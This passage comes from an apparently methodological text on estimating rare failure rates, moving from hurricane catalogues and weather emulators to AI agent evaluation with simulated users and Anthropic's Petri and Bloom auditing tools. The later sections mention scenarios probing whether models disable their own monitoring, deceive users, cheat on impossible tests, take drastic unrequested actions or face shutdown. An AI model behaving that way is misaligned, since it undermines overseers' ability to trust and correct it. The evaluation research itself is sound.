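Most commercial catalogues are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat these checks. Florida deals with this through a public commission, set up by the state legislature in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. An insurer that wants to base its rates on a hurricane model must use one the commission has accepted. The modeller must compare simulated landfall rates with the historical record since 1900, and simulated losses with insurers' actual claims. Specialists in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and software also visit the modeller to examine the code and data.

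The specialists can find faults that no comparison of outputs would reveal, such as a programming error that affects only the strongest storms. The commission also requires the sampling error in each county's estimated losses to be negligible, which a modeller can achieve by simulating more years. It can't require the same of generator error, because measuring that error would take a longer record than the commission has.

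Three Category 5 hurricanes, with winds of at least 70 m/s, struck Florida between 1900 and 2025: one in 1935, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. That is an average of one every 42 years, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in 14 years to one in about 200. Even the count of three depends on later judgement, because meteorologists first classed Andrew and Michael as Category 4 and raised them after re-examining the data.

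### What a 50-year record can reject

All these procedures work well on the body of a distribution. The mean of 50 independent yearly values has a standard error of about 14% of their standard deviation, so a catalogue whose mean is wrong by half a standard deviation will almost certainly fail the check.

The check loses statistical power quickly in the tail. Suppose a modeller counts how often recorded winds exceed the catalogue's T-year wind, and rejects the catalogue if it implies less than a 5% chance of at least that many exceedances. The table shows the chance of rejecting a catalogue that understates the frequency of these winds, assuming independent events and 50 years of data.

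| Return period in the catalogue | Exceedances needed to reject | Power if the event is twice as frequent | Power if it is five times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 20 years | 6 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 years | 4 | 14% | 74% |
| 100 years | 3 | 8% | 46% |
| 500 years | 2 | 2% | 9% |

If the catalogue's 500-year storm comes every 100 years, a check against the record will detect the error about one time in eleven. One such storm in the record isn't enough to show an error, because there would be nearly a 10% chance of seeing it even if the catalogue were correct.

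An exaggerated tail is even harder to reject. If the catalogue's 500-year storm never occurs in reality, a 50-year record will contain none, but there would be a 90% chance of that even if the catalogue's rate were correct. By the rule of three, a modeller would need 1,500 years without such a storm to reject that rate.

### When catalogues disagree

If several catalogues all resemble the record, the spread between them gives some idea of the generator error. Meiler, Vogt and colleagues (2022), in *Intercomparison of regional loss estimates from global synthetic tropical cyclone models*, compared losses from four sets of synthetic cyclones. One set came from STORM, one from Emanuel's physics-based model (which they call the MIT model) and one from CHAZ, a partly physical model from Columbia University. The fourth was made up of observed storms plus 99 randomly shifted copies of each. They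 put all four sets through the same wind, property and damage calculations, so any difference in loss came from the storms.

The sets' frequencies of weak storms differed from the historical record by 8% on average, and those of major storms by 20%. For return periods up to 39 years, the length of the record, the historical loss curve lay well within the range of the four synthetic curves, though this range was already wide. A loss like Hurricane Maria's somewhere in the North Atlantic had a return period that ranged from 6 years in two of the sets to 24 years in STORM. CHAZ produced small losses more often than the other sets in every region.

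The 100-year loss in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific ranged from $169 billion to $359 billion. In the northern Indian Ocean, where the team counted about five cyclones in a typical year and the data are poorer, it was $40 billion for the shifted copies, $106 billion for the MIT model, $109 billion for CHAZ and $246 billion for STORM. At 1,000 years, the uncertainty within each set also grew. For the MIT model, the width of the 90% interval in the Southern Hemisphere was 231% of the loss estimate.

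Two of the disagreements have likely explanations. The shifted copies move a storm's track but keep its original intensity, which makes their landfalls too weak. A comparison with the record should catch this kind of error, and the historical losses did often fall outside the set's 90% range. STORM produces too many intense landfalls in the northern Indian Ocean, probably because its regression rules don't capture the conditions there. About 3% of its cyclones in that region cause more than $100 billion of damage, compared with 0.3–0.4% in CHAZ and the MIT model. Meiler and colleagues advise against using STORM there.

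Estimates from synthetic storms can agree on mild cyclones and still differ on severe ones, as they do around Mumbai. *Estimation of global tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities using the STORM dataset* gives a return period of 66 years for a Category 1 cyclone within 150 km of the city, which is inside the range of 49 to 97 years that Sobel and colleagues found with other synthetic storms. For Category 3 it gives 138 years, while Sobel and colleagues estimated around 500, though they suspected that they had underestimated the hazard.

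Meiler and colleagues conclude that STORM, CHAZ and the MIT model all contain enough severe storms to assess long-term risk reliably. That addresses sampling error, but the models still differ by a factor of 2.3 on the 100-year loss in the northern Indian Ocean. The spread may also understate the generator error, because all four sets are based on much the same observations and could contain the same mistake. Lui (2026) adds that researchers often designed such models to study long-term climate trends over whole ocean basins, and that the models' assumptions limit their use in insurance.

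### Why average scores miss the tail

Forecasters often combine many comparisons into one score. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best score on average. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that proper scoring rules still can't reliably identify tail behaviour.

The argument starts with a mixture of two distributions, F₀ with a light tail of shape ξ₀ and F₁ with a heavy tail of shape ξ₁. If a fraction λ of storms comes from F₁ and the rest from F₀, the mixture has tail shape ξ₁ however small λ is, because only the heavy tail matters far enough out.

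Suppose some score always gave the best average to a forecaster who reports the true shape. At λ = 0, reporting ξ₀ beats reporting ξ₁, and at λ = 1 the order is reversed. The average score of each report changes linearly with λ, so the two reports tie at some λ in between. But the true shape there is ξ₁, so reporting ξ₁ should score strictly better, and this contradiction shows that no such score exists.

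Asking for the whole distribution instead of one number doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that arbitrarily large differences between tails can remain undetected by proper scoring rules. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common choice in weather forecasting, shows how. If the truth is G and the catalogue has F, the catalogue's average score is worse than a perfect one by

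∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

If G is a mixture of F and a small share ε of another distribution H, this equals ε² ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx. Because the share is squared, a rare kind of storm hardly affects the score.

At the place described in the previous section, winds exceed 30 m/s once every two years, with σ = 5. Suppose the catalogue has ξ = 0, but 5% of those winds actually come from a second kind of storm with ξ = 0.5. The catalogue's 500-year wind then occurs every 273 years, and its 10,000-year wind every 1,000 years. Yet a perfect forecast would have an average CRPS of about 2.5 m/s, and the catalogue's is only 0.0007 m/s worse. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take more than 15,000 winds above 30 m/s, or over 30,000 years of records. Counting only the winds above the catalogue's 500-year level would reveal the error much sooner, but would still take nearly 3,000 years.

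The proof assumes that any mixture of the candidate distributions is possible. A modeller who assumes that the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution exactly can estimate ξ from data, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. Sample size is a separate limit. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning forecasts with proper scores, acknowledges both limits and notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

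*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. In the regions around the cyclones, GenCast had a better average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than FourCastNet 3, but it underestimated peak winds by more at short and intermediate lead times.

### Evidence from outside the local record

Natural traces can extend the record by thousands of years. Hurricane surges wash sand over coastal barriers into lakes, where it settles in layers that geologists can date. Large earthquakes drop coastal forests below the tide line and send sediment down the continental slope. Geologists have counted about 19 ruptures of the whole Cascadia fault, off the Pacific coast of North America, in 10,000 years, the last in 1700. That is a rate of roughly one every 500 years, with a sampling error of about 23%, and no written record is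 long enough to match that precision.

The traces are hard to interpret, though. A sand layer shows that water crossed the barrier but indicates only roughly how strong the wind was, and the barrier may have been lower at the time. Geologists also dispute whether earthquakes caused all the Cascadia deposits.

Pooling similar regions is another way to gain data. A magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Tohoku in 2011. Japan's official assessments hadn't allowed for one there, where the written record clearly showed only smaller earthquakes. Similar faults in Kamchatka, Chile, Alaska and Sumatra had already produced earthquakes of about that size or larger, so a worldwide pool would have included them. Thirty comparable regions with 50 years of data each would provide 1,500 years if their events were independent. The modeller has to assume that the regions are comparable, and STORM's losses in the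 northern Indian Ocean show what can go wrong if they aren't. Meiler and colleagues note that when data are scarce, a statistical model must combine larger areas and so loses the differences between them.

Physical limits can rule out some events, but they are little help in estimating how often the possible ones occur. For instance, a wind speed limit of 80 m/s would exclude none of the three 200-year winds in the previous section's table of return levels.

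Modellers can also construct a severe event and check whether the catalogue contains anything like it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the initial conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They chose the changes by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the starting state to bring the simulated outcome closer to a target. The altered storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was over 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

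A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Finding one can expose an omission, but building an exceedance curve also requires the event's frequency. *Assessing Catastrophes* quotes Lin and Emanuel, who introduced the term for cyclones, as saying that predicting a gray swan is useful in practice only if the prediction includes a probability.

### Withholding the strongest storms

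One direct way to test whether a generator can extrapolate is to remove severe events from its training data and see whether it can still produce them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to FourCastNet, an AI model trained on past data to predict global weather six hours ahead.

The researchers trained one version of the model on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This left out a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version with the same amount of milder weather removed. Two more versions lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from random starting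 weights, then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each.

The full and control versions forecast the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In the version trained without strong cyclones, storms stopped deepening at around 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 in these data means below 970 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It scored about as well as the full version on global weather, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the failure.

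The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They forecast intensification for all the cyclones tested, with pressure falling well below 970 hPa in many of the forecasts. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Deep storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, even though the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of those storms.

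*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports the same distinction for rain. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data of three AI models was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, but FuXi stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained many similar storms with at least as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The team concludes that the models learned from those storms, and it found no evidence that they extrapolated from weaker ones. This is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment, because fully retraining such large models without the similar storms was too expensive. The team instead relied on further training with altered data and on measuring which parts of the input influenced the forecast.

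Newer models forecast cyclones better, but this doesn't show whether they can extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, another AI model, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they compared, but underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, whose intensity forecasts beat those of a specialised regional model. Its training data included records of strong storms, so its success shows the value of having such records.

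For a catalogue, the concern is whether long simulations by AI emulators give reliable return periods. Sun and colleagues warn that they may not for storms stronger than any in the emulator's training data, however many years it simulates. They present this as speculation, because they tested five-day forecasts with one model. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025), by contrast, reports that huge emulator ensembles can estimate very rare rain and heat with well-constrained uncertainty, but cautions that its simulations depend on sea temperatures from 2001 to 2022, which may not be representative. Both views can be true, because a huge ensemble reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in what the emulator learned.

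Sun and colleagues suggest a test that could settle part of the question. Researchers would simulate many centuries of weather with a physics-based climate model, train an emulator on a few decades of that simulation, and run the emulator for much longer. They would then compare its extremes with those in the remaining centuries of the simulation. This would give them a long record for checking the tail, although the climate model's own extremes might be wrong.

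## Defining the task population and generating tasks from it

Storm modellers largely agree on what they are estimating, such as the chance per year that the wind at one place exceeds 50 m/s. The refund company has to define its failure rate before it can generate any tasks, and different definitions can give very different rates for the same agent.

### What the rate refers to

The company must first choose the users, tools and period that the rate covers. A rate measured in October may not hold in January, when many customers return gifts. An agent that can pay refunds by itself can fail in ways that an agent advising an employee can't. A workable definition might cover all requests from US customers between February and April that are handled by the current version of the agent, which is authorized to pay refunds of up to $500.

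The company must also choose a unit for its failure rate, such as customers, requests or messages. Suppose 4 million customers send the month's 10 million requests, and the agent makes its usual 100 wrong payments. The rate per request is 1 in 100,000, however those payments are distributed among customers. If each goes to a different customer, 1 customer in 40,000 receives a wrong payment. If five customers receive 20 each, 1 customer in 800,000 does. If an average request takes five messages and the company counts each message as a task, the failure rate is 1 in 500,000.

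For rare and serious failures, the most useful measure is often the average time between them, called the return period. With N tasks a month and a failure rate p, the return period is 1/(Np) months. If a company's agent handles 10 million requests a month and reveals another customer's bank details in 1 request in 100 million, the company should expect a leak about every ten months.

Finally, the company has to decide whether to include deliberate attacks. In the earlier example, one request in 20,000 came with an altered receipt, which led to 100 wrong refunds a month. If someone posts a working receipt online and the share rises to one request in 500, the same agent will make 4,000 wrong refunds a month. No fixed distribution describes attackers who adapt, because what they send depends on what has worked. The company can still estimate a failure rate for an assumed share and type of attack,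 or report how many attempts a skilled team needs before one succeeds. It shouldn't add either figure to its rate of accidental failures, because neither is a forecast.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers describe expected use with an operational profile. Musa (1999), who developed the method, defines it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. His example is Fone Follower, a telephone service that forwards calls. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete, so one call counts once however many steps it takes. Answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 18% of Fone Follower's operations, unanswered ones make up 17%, and fax calls make up 15%. A tester with 1,000 test calls would make 180 of the first kind, 170 of the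 second and 150 fax calls.

The voice-call entries combine the type of call, whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers. They imply that people answer 51% of voice calls to subscribers without a pager (0.18/0.35). The share might be different for subscribers with a pager, so a tester can't just estimate each factor's share separately and multiply the shares.

To build a profile for an AI system, the developer lists the factors that could affect whether the system fails, then counts how often each combination occurs in the logs. The generator draws combinations in those proportions and writes a task for each. The table gives a small invented profile for accidental failures of the refund agent. The last column shows each factor's share among requests that have all the factors in the rows above.

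| Factor | Share of all requests | Share given the factors above |
|---|---|---|
| Order is more than 60 days old | 10% | 10% |
| Customer paid in a foreign currency | 8% | 20% |
| Company has already refunded part of the order | 5% | 25% |
| Customer paid partly with a gift card | 4% | 10% |

The factors depend on one another. For example, foreign orders take longer to arrive, so complaints about them come later. Second refund requests also tend to come later than first ones.

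Suppose the agent sometimes miscalculates the amount still refundable when all four factors are present, wrongly pays 2% of these requests, and makes no other mistakes. If A, B, C and D are the four factors in order, the share of requests with all four is

P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0005.

That is one request in 2,000, or 5,000 a month, and the agent wrongly pays 100 of them. If the generator treats the factors as independent, it multiplies the shares in the middle column instead:

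0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.000016.

The combination now appears in one request in 62,500, and the estimate from the suite is about three wrong payments a month. That understates the failure rate by a factor of 31, even though each factor's share matches the logs exactly. Emanuel and colleagues had the same problem with their storm tracks when they drew wind shear separately. Even if the generator handles the first three factors correctly and treats only gift cards as independent, the combination is still 2.5 times too rare.

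The company's database already records these four factors, so the company could count how often each combination occurs across all requests. A person or a model has to label other factors, such as whether the message mixes up two orders, because they depend on what the customer wrote. A random sample of 100,000 labelled requests would contain about 50 with a combination this rare, so the estimate of its frequency would have a relative standard error of 14%, whereas a sample of 10,000 would contain only about five.

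The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of factors. Four yes-or-no factors have 16 combinations, but ten factors with four values each have more than a million, and most of those would be missing from any labelled sample. The company then has to assume that some factors are independent once others are known. Like a hazard modeller's choice of tail shape, this assumption determines the estimated frequency of cases missing from the sample.

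Logs have another limitation. They describe requests to the old system, and customers may write differently to an agent that answers at once.

### Templates, language models and altered copies

Once the generator has drawn a combination z, it still has to produce a task x. If π(z) is the share of the combination and q(x | z) is the chance that the generator writes x for it, the suite's distribution is

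Q(x) = Σ π(z) q(x | z), summed over all z.

A good profile corrects π. Only the generator's method determines q.

The simplest method is a parameterized template, a fixed text with slots for details such as the item, date and amount. With 50 items, 60 dates and 200 amounts, one template produces 600,000 different requests, and the designer can calculate the exact probability of each. A program can usually work out the right decision from the slot values, which removes much of the labelling by hand. But all 600,000 requests have the same wording apart from the slots, and anything the designer didn't write into a template has probability zero.

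Developers get far more varied wording by prompting a language model to write the tasks. The distribution of tasks then depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and nobody has written it down. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) showed how much these choices matter by having models write political questions for testing bias. Their baseline was 100 questions written by Claude Opus 4.1. With GPT-5, or with web search switched on, the questions were largely neutral. Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. Adding examples with a strong political slant led to slanted questions on both sides. Changing how long the model reasoned made no meaningful difference.

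All of these sets can be used to find bias, but they would give different failure rates for a system that handles neutral questions well and slanted ones badly. The refund company can avoid part of the problem by first drawing the four factors from its profile, then asking the model only to write a message that fits them. The model then controls the wording but not how often foreign-currency orders appear. Its messages can still be clearer or better spelled than those of real customers.

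A third method alters real tasks from the logs, for instance by changing names, amounts or phrasing. This keeps many details that no designer would think to include. Like the shifted copies of past storms in Meiler and colleagues' comparison, the altered tasks follow the distribution of the original sample, slightly spread out. A kind of request missing from the logs will therefore usually be missing from the altered tasks too. Alterations can also change the right answer. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, moving an order's date from 29 days ago to 31 makes a correct refund wrong.

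Altered copies are also less informative than the same number of separate tasks. With its diversity setting at 0.2, Bloom builds a suite of 50 tests from ten scenarios and four altered copies of each. If the correlation within each group of five is 0.5, the divisor for clustered tests is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 50 tests provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Replaying real conversations unaltered avoids this loss of information, but limits the suite to what customers have already sent.

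### Simulated users

Many tasks unfold over several messages, and what the customer writes next depends on the agent's reply. Developers therefore have a second language model play the customer. At turn t, let hₜ be the conversation so far, uₜ the simulated customer's message and rₜ the agent's reply. The chance of a whole conversation is the product over turns of

q(uₜ | hₜ) × a(rₜ | hₜ, uₜ),

where q describes the simulator and a the agent. If the company replaces the agent, the customer messages in the suite change too, even though the simulator is the same. A specification therefore has to fix the simulator and the facts it starts from, since it can't list the conversations in advance.

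τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, works this way. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each gives the simulated customer a goal and some personal details, and a program checks whether the agent leaves the database in the correct final state. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the simulator's instructions are to reveal information gradually and not to invent any, and it ends the conversation only when it has achieved the goal. A real customer might give up halfway.

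Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 adults play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. With the most favourable simulator, the measured failure rate was 22.2% rather than 36.4%, about two-fifths too low.

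Differences in the transcripts may explain this. Short messages made up 29.0% of human turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent rarely had to work out which order the customer meant, whereas a person might give only a first name. People also complained more openly when the conversation went badly.

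In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gap depends on who the users are. When they kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator, success on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18 retail tasks. The set had three tasks for each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5 in runs with a GPT-4o simulator.

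The agent succeeded with US participants 45.2% of the time. The simulated success rates for the chosen tasks average 50% by design, so the overall gap is modest, but some groups of tasks show larger gaps, in both directions. The agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since each simulated rate comes from only five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing all five.

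All the groups worked from the same pool of tasks, so chance in those five runs can't explain the differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The average gap between simulated and human success, weighted across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Because success varied by dialect, an operational profile should include dialect, and one standard simulated customer can't represent that variation.

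The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was usually at fault. A company that fixed its agent using only simulated conversations might never see the misunderstandings that cause most failures with real customers.

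Attempts to fix simulators have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling simulated users to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the groups with the largest errors. Zhou and colleagues used what they had learned from people to write a prompt for GPT-5-mini, which they tried on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* notes a similar difficulty in ConvApparel, a Google collection of 4,146 shopping conversations between people and AI systems. ConvApparel's prompted simulator was told to quit if overly annoyed, but it still differed from people.

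User simulators can also be trained on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Naous and colleagues, who found that assistants performed substantially worse with a simulator trained this way. They interpret this as more realistic users exposing hidden weaknesses. But Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8B, which imitates users, and found that assistants succeeded less often with all four than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A lower success rate is therefore evidence of realism only if the simulated behaviour also matches people's.

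An estimated failure rate depends more on the mix of user behaviours than on whether any single conversation looks human. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups conversations by user behaviour and compares how often each group occurs with real and simulated users. It claims to be the first work to measure this. The refund company could make a similar comparison and adjust its generator accordingly. For example, if 12% of its customers leave before the agent decides, the generator could draw "leaves early" as a fifth factor, although ConvApparel suggests that the simulator may not act this out convincingly.

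All these comparisons measure ordinary success rates on at most 165 tasks, so they don't show how to correct estimates of failure rates near 1 in 100,000. The people in both studies were also playing roles with goals taken from τ-bench, so the results test how simulated customers behave but not whether τ-bench contains the right mix of problems.

### Agents that build whole scenarios

Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, automate more of the work by using a language model to generate the simulated user, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model under test) and any documents or software tools the scenario needs.

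Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with a researcher's hunch, for instance that a model will disable its own monitoring if it finds a reason to. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph outlining the situation. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and talks to the model under test. The auditor can send messages, create tools and make up the tools' results. It can also write the start of the tested model's reply, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception of the user. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seed instructions.

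This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the scores don't measure how often they happen in real use. When the tested model refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again, which an ordinary customer can't do. The auditor's persistence also affects the result. Anthropic found that early versions of the auditor sometimes pushed models into the behaviour and sometimes gave up after one setback, so it adjusted the prompt to balance the two.

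The choice of seeds affects the measured rate even more directly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds and explains that absolute scores depend on how many of them could plausibly elicit the behaviour, "which is largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give the model a reason to deceive someone, and it does so in half of those 20. Its deception rate is 10/181, or 5.5%. If the researchers add 20 more seeds of the same kind, the same model's rate rises to 20/201, or 10%. Anthropic recommends comparing models on the same seeds instead, which avoids this problem.

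Even changes meant only to improve realism can alter the measured failure rate. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Several models then took fewer unrequested drastic actions. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was likely because the opportunities for such actions now came later, among routine material, and some models missed them.

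Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. To see whether a model would cheat, they asked it to fix a bug when one of the software tests was impossible to pass. A judge model then compared each transcript with one from a real coding session and tried to identify the Petri transcript. It chose wrongly in 4.6% of comparisons without the real materials and 32.8% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the transcripts apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

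The improvement makes each scenario look more like real use, but it doesn't show how often real users ask for something impossible. A realistic scenario can still occur only once in a million sessions. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the same resources almost never fooled the judge. Rewriting the seed raised the rate at which the judge was fooled to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the situation itself gave the test away.

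Gupta and colleagues built Bloom to measure one chosen behaviour in more depth. It has four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour, each with a user, a system prompt and a setting.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and simulates any tools. It continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
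4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole suite.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. It differs from the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues, which applies to repeated runs of one fixed task. In the published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 conversations for each of four behaviours on 16 models.

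Two of the stages, ideation and rollout, are likely to push the rate above that in ordinary use. Ideation targets the behaviour, so the scenarios come from the dangerous part of the target distribution, or from outside it. Rollout then gives the model several chances to misbehave. If a model has a 3% chance of misbehaving at each turn, it will do so at least once in 14% of five-turn conversations. However, in tests of a model's bias towards its own work, conversations longer than one turn tended to lower the rate, because the model could take back a biased first answer.

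The result also depends on which model runs the conversation. One test used a version of Claude instructed to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was only about 1 point higher than ordinary Claude's when GPT-5 ran the conversation, but about 6 points higher when the other models did.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true rate to compare Bloom's results with. They instead tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately given a quirk, and it did so for nine of ten quirks. For the tenth, the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one. In a separate test of self-preference among four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every setting, though the order of the others changed with the evaluator's reasoning effort.

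These are good reasons to trust Bloom for comparing models. Repeated suites from the same settings also tend to give similar failure rates, but this only shows that sampling error is small. Bloom estimates p_Q, the failure rate on the generator's own scenarios. Estimating p from it would require knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, and connected Bloom to it. An add-on called Dish can run tests inside the real software that surrounds a deployed model. This makes the tests more like real use, but the researcher still chooses which situations to test.

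### Records for later weighting

A company that keeps the right records can later reweight generated tasks without running them again. A task's weight is its share in real use divided by its share in the suite. Suppose the four-factor refund combination makes up one in 2,000 real requests, but the company uses it for one in 40 generated tasks to see more failures. Each of those tasks then gets a weight of 0.0005/0.025 = 0.02. The table lists the records the generator has to save.

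| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Value of every factor | Look up the task's real share in the operational profile |
| Probability of drawing those values | Calculate the weight |
| Random seed | Repeat the draw of factors |
| Full prompt, examples and sampling settings | Identify how the model came to write this wording |
| Exact versions of the generator, simulator and tested system | Separate a change in the system from a change in the suite |
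| Original task, for an altered copy | Group copies that tend to pass or fail together |
| Rejected tasks and the reason for rejection | Account for the effect of filters |
| Turn limit, stopping rule and any rollbacks | Determine how many chances to fail each task gave |

"Seed" has three meanings in these records. In statistics it is the number that starts a random sequence, in Petri it is the paragraph that outlines a scenario, and in Bloom it is the file with all the settings. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* advises including the full settings file when citing results.

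The settings are easy to overlook because the tools supply defaults. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri, defaults to 30 turns with rollback allowed, while Petri Bloom defaults to 15 turns with no rollback. The same scenario could therefore produce different failure rates in the two tools.

Variations need labels as well. Petri Bloom can take five scenarios and add two versions of each, one with a trivial change and one in which the user is under emotional pressure, for a total of 15 tests. A third of the suite then involves emotional pressure. If a model fails 2% of the time under pressure and 0.1% otherwise, its failure rate on the suite is 0.73%. If only 5% of real users are under emotional pressure, its failure rate in real use is about 0.2%. The company can correct for this difference only if it recorded which variation each test had.

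Evaluators should also save the generated text, because they may not be able to reproduce it. Bloom generates different conversations each time, even from the same file, and companies withdraw old models. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but Anthropic had already retired it.

With these records, the company can update its estimate when its customers change. If next quarter's logs show that the four-factor combination has become twice as common, it doubles those tasks' weights, reduces the others slightly and recalculates. It can also relabel old tasks for a factor it hadn't thought of, such as whether a message mixes up two orders, but it can reweight for that factor only if the generator wrote some messages like that.

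## How a task generator can bias the estimated tail

Reweighting cannot add a kind of task that the generator never produced. The maximum error in the estimated failure rate depends on how much the target distribution, P, differs from the generator's mix of tasks, Q.

Let F be the set of tasks on which the agent fails. The company wants to know P(F), the share of real tasks that fall in F, but its suite estimates Q(F), the share of generated tasks that do. Suppose the company has run so many generated refund requests that it knows Q(F) is exactly 1 in 100,000. Sampling error is then zero, and any remaining error comes from the generator.

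### Three bounds on the true rate

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of tasks. Since F is such a set,

P(F) ≤ Q(F) + TV(P, Q).

A distance of 0.01 would mean a very realistic generator. If a request were equally likely to be real or generated, even the best possible judge would classify it correctly only 50.5% of the time, and it would take about 40,000 such judgements to show that the judge wasn't guessing. Yet the true failure rate could be about 1%, a thousand times the suite's estimate, if 1% of real requests are of a kind that the generator never writes and the agent always gets wrong.

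Current user simulators behave very differently from real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* trained simple classifiers to distinguish real users' behaviour from that of 24 simulators, with accuracies from 90.9% to 99.6%. An accuracy of a implies a total variation distance of at least 2a − 1, so even the most realistic simulator by this measure was at least about 0.82 from real users. With a distance that large, a system that never failed in simulation could still fail with real users 82% of the time, so the total variation bound doesn't help to estimate rare failures.

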